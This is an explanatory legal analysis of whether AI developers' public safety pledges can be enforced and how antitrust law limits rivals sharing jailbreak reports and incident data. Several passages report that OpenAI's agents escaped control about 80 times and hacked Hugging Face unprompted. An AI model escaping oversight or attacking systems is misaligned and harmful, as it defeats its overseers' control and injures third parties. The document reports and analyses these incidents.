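Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without a bargain. Under Section 90 of the Restatement, the company must have made a promise that it should reasonably have expected someone to act on. The other side must have acted or held back because of the promise, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", and often awards only what the claimant spent or lost by relying on the promise.

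The doctrine can apply to promises too vague to be contracts. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a supermarket chain told Joseph Hoffman that he could have a franchise store for an investment of $18,000. On its advice he sold his bakery, bought and sold a small grocery to gain experience, and paid for an option on land. The chain then kept raising the amount. The two sides had never agreed on the size of the store or the terms of the lease, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court still allowed Hoffman to recover his losses. It did not award him the store or the profits he might have made from it.

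California courts require a clear and unambiguous promise, which makes the pledges hard to use. A rival would also need evidence that it changed its behaviour because of the promise. Under the Charter, a developer would most naturally claim that it slowed its training or spent more on safety because it believed OpenAI would help it instead of racing it. Board minutes that cite the clause, followed by a change in the budget, would be good evidence, but a press release praising OpenAI's attitude would be poor evidence. A developer that kept training at full speed would have no evidence that it relied on the promise.

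OpenAI repeated the promise, which helps the rival's case. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cites the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives "with a good outcome". OpenAI plainly wanted readers to find the promise reassuring, so it could hardly claim surprise that someone did. But it could want to reassure the public without expecting a competitor to rearrange its business. Reliance on the promise after April 2026 would also be harder to justify.

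Reliance on the Accord is an even weaker basis for a claim. Suppose a signatory cancelled its contract with an incident-response firm because it expected the other five to send logs in an emergency. The companies promised only to meet about standards, so a court would probably find that the signatory had relied on its own expectations rather than on anything the others promised.

A private message may give a company a much stronger claim than a public pledge. Suppose that during an attack, a manager at company A writes to company B, "Take your service offline tonight and we'll send you our logs by morning." B does so and loses $3 million in sales, but A sends nothing. The promise is clear, B did exactly what A asked, and B can prove its loss. B might also have an ordinary contract, because A asked for the shutdown in exchange for the logs. Staff who handle urgent requests should therefore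 save such messages, and those at the company offering help should know who has authority to send them.

In England, by contrast, courts since *Combe v Combe* (1951) have generally allowed promissory estoppel as a defence against someone who goes back on a promise, but not as grounds for suing them. Baird Textile had supplied Marks & Spencer for about thirty years when Marks & Spencer ended the relationship. Baird sued, and in 2001 the Court of Appeal found no contract with sufficiently definite terms and no estoppel that could replace one.

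### Could it enforce a promise made to someone else?

A company that isn't party to a contract may be able to enforce it as a third-party beneficiary. Under section 302 of the Restatement, it must be an intended beneficiary, meaning the parties wanted to give it the benefit and recognising its right would carry out their intention. A company that merely happens to gain is an incidental beneficiary and can't sue. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that benefiting the outsider must have been a motivating purpose of the contract, and that a lawsuit by the outsider must fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

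The most encouraging precedent for a rival, *Microsoft v. Motorola*, came from this route. Motorola owned patents that any maker of Wi-Fi or video equipment had to use to follow two technical standards. It had promised the standards bodies, the IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union, to license those patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products such as the Xbox. Microsoft sued, and the federal court in Seattle held that Motorola's promises were contracts that Microsoft could enforce as a third-party beneficiary.

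Although "reasonable" is a vague word, the judge set a specific royalty after a trial in which both sides presented comparable licences. It came to under $2 million a year, where Motorola's demand would have brought in billions. A jury then awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million, mostly for the cost of moving a distribution centre out of Germany, where Motorola had sought an order to stop Microsoft's sales. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 2015.

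The case shows that a public promise to help competitors can be enforceable. Motorola's promise was enforceable because Motorola made it to a named organisation, it covered identifiable patents, and in return Motorola's technology went into a standard that the whole industry had to follow. The judge could also find market prices for similar patents. OpenAI made its Charter promise to no particular organisation and gained no place in a standard. There are no published prices for frontier model weights, although the published rates for using models over the internet might help a court value evaluation access.

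The AI companies could move closer to Motorola's position if the Accord signatories, or the Frontier Model Forum, adopted a standard for incident reports and required each member to sign a written assurance that it would send its reports to other users of the standard. A developer that didn't receive a report would then have a serious argument that it had a right to one. Nothing published about the Accord meetings suggests that the signatories have done this.

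*Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011) supports the opposite conclusion. Drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the US government that capped the prices they charged certain clinics. A Californian county that ran clinics sued over alleged overcharges, and the Supreme Court ruled that it could not. The agreements were clearly meant to lower the clinics' prices, but they only restated duties in a federal statute, and private lawsuits would have interfered with the agency that enforced those duties. The Accord doesn't restate a statute, so the ruling wouldn't settle a case about it, but it does show that benefiting from an agreement with the government isn't enough to give a company the right to enforce it.

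The Accord's wording doesn't help an outsider either. The companies wrote that the steps would give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence, so competitors are included only as members of the public, at best. The contracts the companies sign to carry out the Accord may be real contracts, but they probably don't help a rival either. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and that their work supports its commitments under the Accord. The evaluators will get access to items such as training data, source code and saved versions of models. Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds. A competitor that learned from those publications would still be an incidental beneficiary.

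In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 sets a more mechanical test. The contract must either state that the outsider may enforce it or contain a term that purports to benefit the outsider, and it must identify the outsider by name, class or description. The parties can exclude the right, and lawyers routinely do so in commercial contracts. American drafters often add a similar clause stating that there are no third-party beneficiaries, so an outsider hoping to enforce a contract should check for such a clause first.

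### Does anyone have to negotiate?

Since the Charter leaves the specifics to later agreements, a qualifying project might accept that it has no right to weights or staff yet, but still argue that OpenAI must at least negotiate with it honestly.

*SIGA v. PharmAthene* shows how expensive a duty to negotiate can be. In 2006 the drug company SIGA was short of money to develop a smallpox treatment. It discussed a merger with PharmAthene, which lent it $3 million. In case the merger fell through, the two companies also drew up a term sheet for a licence, marked "Non Binding Terms". But in both the loan agreement and the merger agreement, they promised to negotiate a licence in good faith in line with the term sheet. The drug then did well in tests and won government funding. SIGA let the merger lapse and demanded $100 million upfront instead of the $6 million on the term sheet.

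The Delaware courts found that SIGA had acted in bad faith. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court held that PharmAthene could recover the profits it had expected from the licence if the two companies would have agreed on one without SIGA's bad faith. The trial court put the loss at $113 million. Interest and costs raised the award to about $195 million, and the Supreme Court affirmed it in 2015.

PharmAthene's claim depended on an express duty to negotiate, in signed agreements between two named companies, and on a term sheet with enough numbers for a judge to work out what the final licence would have contained. OpenAI's Charter isn't a signed agreement with a named company, and it has no term sheet. OpenAI also didn't promise in it to negotiate in good faith. The Accord companies promised to meet, which is a little closer to a duty to negotiate, but they listed no terms for a sharing agreement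 to come out of those meetings.

The case matters more to two developers who have started negotiating. If they sign a two-page outline for exchanging incident data and agree to negotiate the rest in good faith, Delaware law may hold them to the outline even if it is marked "non-binding". California law offers less protection. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins* (2002), a court of appeal accepted that a company can breach a contract to negotiate but limited damages to what the other side had spent in reliance on it. English law offers the least. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords refused to enforce a bare agreement to negotiate in good faith, partly because each negotiator is entitled to pursue its own interests. A developer that wants this protection should therefore choose the governing law with care.

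### What happened to OpenAI's alleged founding agreement

The best-known attempt to hold an AI developer to its early promises is *Musk v. OpenAI*. In February 2024, Elon Musk filed a complaint in a California state court alleging that he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. He had no single signed contract and relied on emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024 and brought a new one in federal court two months later.

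By the trial in spring 2026, the dispute had moved away from contract. Musk argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by misusing money he gave for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). He had given about $38 million. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

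On May 18, after less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided who was right about the promise. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) confirms from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about time. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, so anyone citing the case should check what has happened since.

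The case therefore sets no precedent on whether a founding promise is binding. It does show the risk of waiting to sue, since the jury found that Musk knew as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. A developer that believes OpenAI abandoned its Charter promise in April 2026 should assume that the time limit for suing may have started then. California generally allows four years to sue on a written contract and two on an oral one, Delaware usually allows three, and England allows six.

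Musk was also better placed to claim such a right than a competitor that has only read the Charter online. He had helped to found OpenAI, exchanged private emails with the people who allegedly made the promise, and given them money.

### Can a regulator enforce the pledge?

A public authority can act on a misleading pledge even if no company has a contract. But a broken pledge isn't automatically deceptive. The authority generally has to show either that the company misled people when it made the pledge, for instance because it never meant to keep it, or that it kept advertising a practice it had already dropped.

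The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Customers may well choose a model because its developer claims to test it safely. It would be harder to show that they care whether the developer sends incident reports to its competitors. A rival can complain to the FTC but can't sue under section 5.

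The FTC's usual remedies wouldn't give a rival anything to use. When the agency has intervened over companies' models, it has ordered them deleted. In 2021, for example, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models the company had trained on users' pictures.

One exception involves a promise that National Semiconductor made to the IEEE in 1994 to license a networking technology to anyone for a single payment of $1,000. Years later a company called N-Data, which had acquired the patents, demanded much more. In 2008 the FTC, by three votes to two, treated the broken promise as unfair and obtained a settlement that required N-Data to offer the licence at the original price. Competitors did get the resource through public enforcement, but because N-Data settled, no court tested the theory. The case also differs greatly from an order to hand over secret weights, because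 the promise had a fixed price and covered patents that anyone could already read.

State attorneys general enforce their states' laws against deception, and several have sued OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, California's Rob Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has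 ruled on the allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state counted once, the two named OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 between them. If each misleading statement to each user counted, the total could be far larger. Competitors would not receive any of the penalties.

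An order to return property covers only what someone lost. A court might order OpenAI to give back data that its agents took, but not OpenAI's own logs, which never belonged to Hugging Face. A private company can sue under the same California law if it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, but the same limit applies.

Florida filed an earlier case on June 1. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users its product was safe. Like most of the other state cases, this one is about harm to ChatGPT users and does not involve a competitor's need for safety information.

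California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies more specifically to AI developers. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate the developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. If a developer's framework promised to warn other labs of certain dangers within 48 hours, the developer would be legally required to do so. But only the Attorney General can bring a case for the penalty, so a lab that got no warning could only ask the Attorney General to act. The lab also couldn't use a public-records request to get the incident reports that developers file with the state, because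 the statute exempts them. From 2027 the state is to publish anonymised, combined summaries of these reports each year.

Securities law applies to developers with listed shares, such as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to companies preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was doing in 2026. A company that makes a materially misleading statement to investors may face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission and lawsuits from shareholders. Courts often dismiss claims over general statements of good intentions, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A precise claim, such as "we share every serious incident with our peers", would be riskier. A rival could sue only if it had bought or sold the shares, and it would recover its loss on them rather than receive the incident reports.

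The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets competitors sue each other over false advertising. A developer that lost customers because a rival falsely advertised its record of cooperation could seek damages and an order to stop the advertisements. The rival could comply with the order by deleting the claim, without sharing anything.

Public enforcement sometimes brings out information. OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office about its roughly 80 losses of control, and Attorney General Bonta then put the figure in a public complaint along with details of other incidents. Every other developer can read the complaint, but they can't choose what the state reveals or when. The complaint appeared four months after the attack.

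## Competition law checks before rivals share

Courts generally won't enforce an agreement that breaks competition law, even if it names the parties, the resource and the deadline. The problem usually comes up earlier, when one developer asks another for a jailbreak report or a set of logs and the second developer's lawyers have to decide whether it may reply. Some refusals on competition grounds are sound, but others are overcautious, because the law treats a technical warning very differently from a promise to hold back a product.

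### How section 1 of the Sherman Act works

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements. If OpenAI delays a model over safety worries and Google then delays one for its own reasons, neither has broken section 1. But if they agree to delay, a court may have to decide whether the agreement is reasonable.

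Rivals who agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output break the law per se, so a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement and doesn't have to show its effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harm to competition. The Supreme Court restated the three steps of this test in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). First, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies then have to give a procompetitive reason for it, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

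A restriction inside a larger project can also get the milder test. Suppose two developers build a joint evaluation for dangerous biology skills and agree not to train their models on its questions. The agreement restricts both developers, but the evaluation would be worthless without it. A court would probably call the restriction ancillary, meaning subordinate to a legitimate project and reasonably necessary for it. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia want new federal guidance to make clear that a restriction isn't ancillary merely because it accompanies a lawful project, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* (2026).

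Safety is a difficult justification for an agreement between rivals, because the rule of reason counts benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers can still argue that joint testing makes their models more reliable, which buyers want, but not that competition has to stop because it makes developers careless. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because its gravest risks fall on people who aren't party to any sale, but he doesn't rely on this.

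The Justice Department and the FTC can sue over an unlawful agreement, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too, and a successful private plaintiff recovers three times its loss. Reassurance from one of these enforcers doesn't bind the others.

### Four requests in order of risk

A jailbreak report that company A sends to company B describes an attack technique and perhaps a fix, and sharing it leaves both companies as free to compete as before. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) lists vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques among the subjects that most resemble ordinary cybersecurity sharing, which American agencies have long accepted. The danger comes from attached details that B doesn't need, such as which customer reported the jailbreak or how much revenue it put at risk,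 so A should remove them.

Evaluation results on an unreleased model carry more risk. Suppose A tells B that its next model can break into corporate networks unaided. B learns of a danger, but it also learns how advanced A's model is and may decide to take longer over its own. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that exchanging even price information isn't illegal per se, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason here. The Justice Department still watches exchanges between competitors, including those through an intermediary. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the department recently filed statements in two cases about a third-party benchmarking service. A can lower the risk by describing the test and the type of failure without the score, and by sending the report to safety staff at B who have no say over releases.

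When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may be the reason, though ordinary secrecy would explain it just as well.

Sharing release dates rarely serves a safety purpose, and a rival can use them to plan its own launches. If developer A privately tells developer B that it will launch in March and B then moves its launch to May, a plaintiff could ask a jury to infer that the two had agreed not to launch at the same time. Companies do sometimes need to agree on a date for disclosing a flaw that affects both their models, so that neither publishes it before both have a fix. Such an agreement delays news of the flaw but does not restrict what either company releases.

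An agreement to slow development is the riskiest of the four, because a court could classify it as a restriction on output without ever weighing the safety argument. The risk depends heavily on the agreement's form. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

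Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it, and other developers should pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. They described four versions, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses separately:

- Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so the risk is low.
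- The labs sign a contract with one another to pause. They risk condemnation per se.
- Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.
- A statute or regulation requires the pause. Labs that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

The features that would make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement, as Felstead points out.

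OpenAI's Charter raises the same difficulty. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with another project, but it would need to sign a separate agreement before assisting that project, and Felstead thinks this agreement could amount to an unlawful restriction on output. Courts might therefore refuse to enforce the agreement even if OpenAI signed it.

### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements, or coordinating more loosely, with the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limits on "technical development", and any agreement it prohibits is void. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers who write a common safety standard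 should therefore make it a minimum that any of them may exceed.

EU law provides for public benefits more clearly than American law does. Under Article 101(3), a restrictive agreement is lawful if it promotes technical progress or improves production, passes a fair share of the benefit to consumers, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. In 1999 the Commission used this provision to clear an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. Developers could make a similar argument about unsafe models. They would have to judge for themselves whether they met the conditions, because the EU ended its system of advance notification in 2004. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, a limit that the largest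 developers might exceed. The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has very similar rules.

### What the American protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint ventures, including those for testing prototypes and exchanging research information. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they avoid triple damages for the notified conduct. A plaintiff who wins a case over that conduct recovers only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, where it might otherwise have recovered three times the loss.

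The Act doesn't make a venture lawful, so the partners can still lose an antitrust case. As Felstead notes, it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't cover an agreement to slow development. The agencies also publish a notice that names the partners. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the process will generally be unavailable for AI safety work, because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research. That objection is fair for an engineer who wants to call a counterpart tonight, but much weaker for two companies that sign a standing agreement, since they could notify the agencies long before the first emergency.

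A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The letter doesn't bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. The process works best for a defined programme. In 2000, for example, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information on cyber threats.

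Reviews often take months, according to Just Security, and so do the FTC's similar advisory opinions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer requests about public-health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information, but even that would be too slow for a company in the middle of an attack.

### Whether the 2015 cybersecurity exemption still applies

The strongest protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. Unlike a business review letter, the exemption also applies to private lawsuits and largely to state antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information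 that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The exemption doesn't cover prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

If one frontier developer's agents attacked another developer, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Act would cover most of the information the victim needed, such as server names, stolen credentials and the attack code. It fits jailbreaks less well, because it defines a threat by the harm to an information system or the data on it. A jailbreak that makes a customer-service agent leak users' records probably qualifies, but one that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen probably doesn't. Felstead sees some merit in a broader reading that would include safety research but wants Congress to settle the question.

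As of early December 2026, the Act is due to expire on December 11. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, and Congress extended it in September in a stopgap funding bill (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

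On December 3, Senate majority leader John Thune started the process for a government funding package that might include the defence bill. He was still negotiating its contents, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). A company that wants to rely on the exemption should check whether it is in force on the day it shares. Under the Act's sunset clause, sharing that took place before a lapse stays protected.

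### Which agency guidance applies

Competitors in the US now have no general federal guidance on collaboration. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated methods and failed to address technologies such as AI, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In February 2026 the agencies began a public inquiry into new guidance, which the Justice Department (2026) said could build on the old guidelines. They later moved the comment deadline to May 21. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still asking for the new guidance.

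In a narrower 2014 policy statement, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement was still on the department's list, *Guidelines and Policy Statements*, in February 2026. It covers technical material such as threat signatures and does not protect exchanges about output or strategy. A court might find it persuasive, but it can't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

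Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, said in September that the administration was considering whether to update this statement for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* (2026).

### The waiver dispute

Woodward was responding to an argument that had begun a few days earlier, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in a September 12 essay that developers in democratic countries coordinate the pace of their work. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already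 been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He also said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety (Business Today, 2026).

Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they were talking about different activities. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei's proposal included capability checkpoints that a model would have to pass before further development, and possibly limits on computing power. A careful lawyer would want Congress to provide legal protection before a client agreed to that. Lehane compared OpenAI's talks to safety cooperation in the aviation industry. Existing law probably allows the talks if they cover test methods and incidents, but Lehane's assurance no longer holds if they move on to timetables.

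Competition officials mostly agreed with Lehane on the law. Woodward offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern and said none had asked. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more suspicious of the companies' motives. Mondaq reports that he said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

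The companies' request seems to have grown well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations. By October 7, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### The suit against four developers

On September 18, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI) in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mainly on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

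Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also rely on a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs described competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally and asked the government to support a global effort.

The plaintiffs will find it hard to show that the companies had an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and parallel behaviour alone isn't enough. Several endorsements on the same day are better evidence than imitation, since each company knew from public statements what the others wanted. But a chief executive can endorse a proposal without committing the company to it, and Amodei's remarks about needing government support suggest that he didn't think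 the companies had a deal. The July statement helps the plaintiffs even less, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government.

Private talks would make better evidence. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work gives the plaintiffs an obvious reason to demand the records. No ruling appears in press reports since September, but the court's docket would show the current status.

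### Whether the Accord acts as a waiver

Eleven days after the suit, six companies promised in the White House Accord to meet regularly, and President Trump also signed it. His signature did not give the companies the waiver Amodei had asked for. A president can direct how the Justice Department enforces competition law, but he can't stop states and private plaintiffs from suing under it, and the next president can reverse his enforcement policy.

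The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). Oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known of the purchases and approved them. The Court held that officials who "winked at" the programme could not give it immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity.

The promise to meet has some value because its stated purpose is to set safety standards and best practices, and courts usually judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason. Minutes showing that the meetings kept to that purpose would help the companies in court. The January 2027 deadline for minimum internal standards will need more care. There may be no agreement to challenge if each company sets its own minimum, but if all six adopt one standard that keeps a model off the market until it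 passes, a plaintiff could call it a restriction on output.

The executive can offer something close to a waiver under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence to antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The Attorney General first has to publish a finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The Accord's published text doesn't invoke Section 708.

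### Proposals for a safe harbour

Felstead suggests that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to permit output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress could also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover AI risks, or write a similar exemption. In the meantime, the antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines with safe harbours for safety research.

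A bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026. The bill is modeled on CISA 2015 and would protect companies that share information or help each other with six categories of AI security risk. These include chemical, biological and cyber weapons; theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. It would also protect coordinated delays in development or release if the companies notify the Justice Department first. Just Security published a case for the bill, but its contributors are not neutral. They had drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

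The proposals differ most in what happens when someone sues. If Congress only amended the cooperative research Act, developers that paused together would still have to defend the pause under the rule of reason. If they lost but had notified the agencies, they would owe only actual damages. Under the bill, they would have a full defence to damages if they proved they had acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk. A court could still order them to stop if their conduct was likely to make the risk worse.

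The word "exclusive" sets a strict standard, which a joint response to distillation might not meet. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Distillation by Chinese labs could be a covered risk under the bill, but it also takes customers from American developers. A plaintiff could argue that any joint response was meant both to address the risk and to protect the developers' business.

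New guidance would be quicker than either statute, but Just Security points out that it wouldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The 2014 statement on cybersecurity left companies uncertain enough that Congress legislated the following year. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still preferred guidance to an exemption, and one asked for prompt answers to business review requests. None of these reforms would require a developer to share anything, so a rival would still need a contract, but the developer would find it harder to cite antitrust law as a reason not to sign one.

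Opponents of an exemption fear that developers would use safety as a cover for collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks without one. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, steel producers had recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its 1980 meeting against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal to allow them lost by four votes, and the pipes' manufacturer later won an antitrust case against the largest steel producer.

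Developers of closed models could similarly put open-weight models, such as the one Hugging Face used in July, at a disadvantage by adopting a safety standard that only a company hosting its own model could meet. The standard might be justified, since a developer that finds a flaw can't recall weights it has published. But it would also benefit the companies that wrote it, and under the bipartisan bill they wouldn't need the Justice Department's approval for the standard or for a delay. The objection applies much less to sharing a jailbreak report or an incident log, because that helps a rival fix its model and keep competing.

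## Contracts for sharing incident data

In March 2025, six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement on sharing jailbreak reports and incident information with one another. It is the closest thing the industry has to a standing contract for incident data. The terms described in published accounts apply when a member decides to share, but those accounts don't describe any duty to share.

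### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers settling the scope and the legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can share three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data).
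- Threats, meaning attempts to get into frontier models or manipulate them without permission. Examples include who the attackers may be and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking, help with biological weapons, or a model's ability to act on its own.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits best under capabilities of concern, because OpenAI's models hacked a real company without anyone telling them to. It fits less well under threats, because the target was a hosting company's systems rather than a frontier model.

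Recipients may use what they get only for listed purposes. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum names nine of these covered uses:

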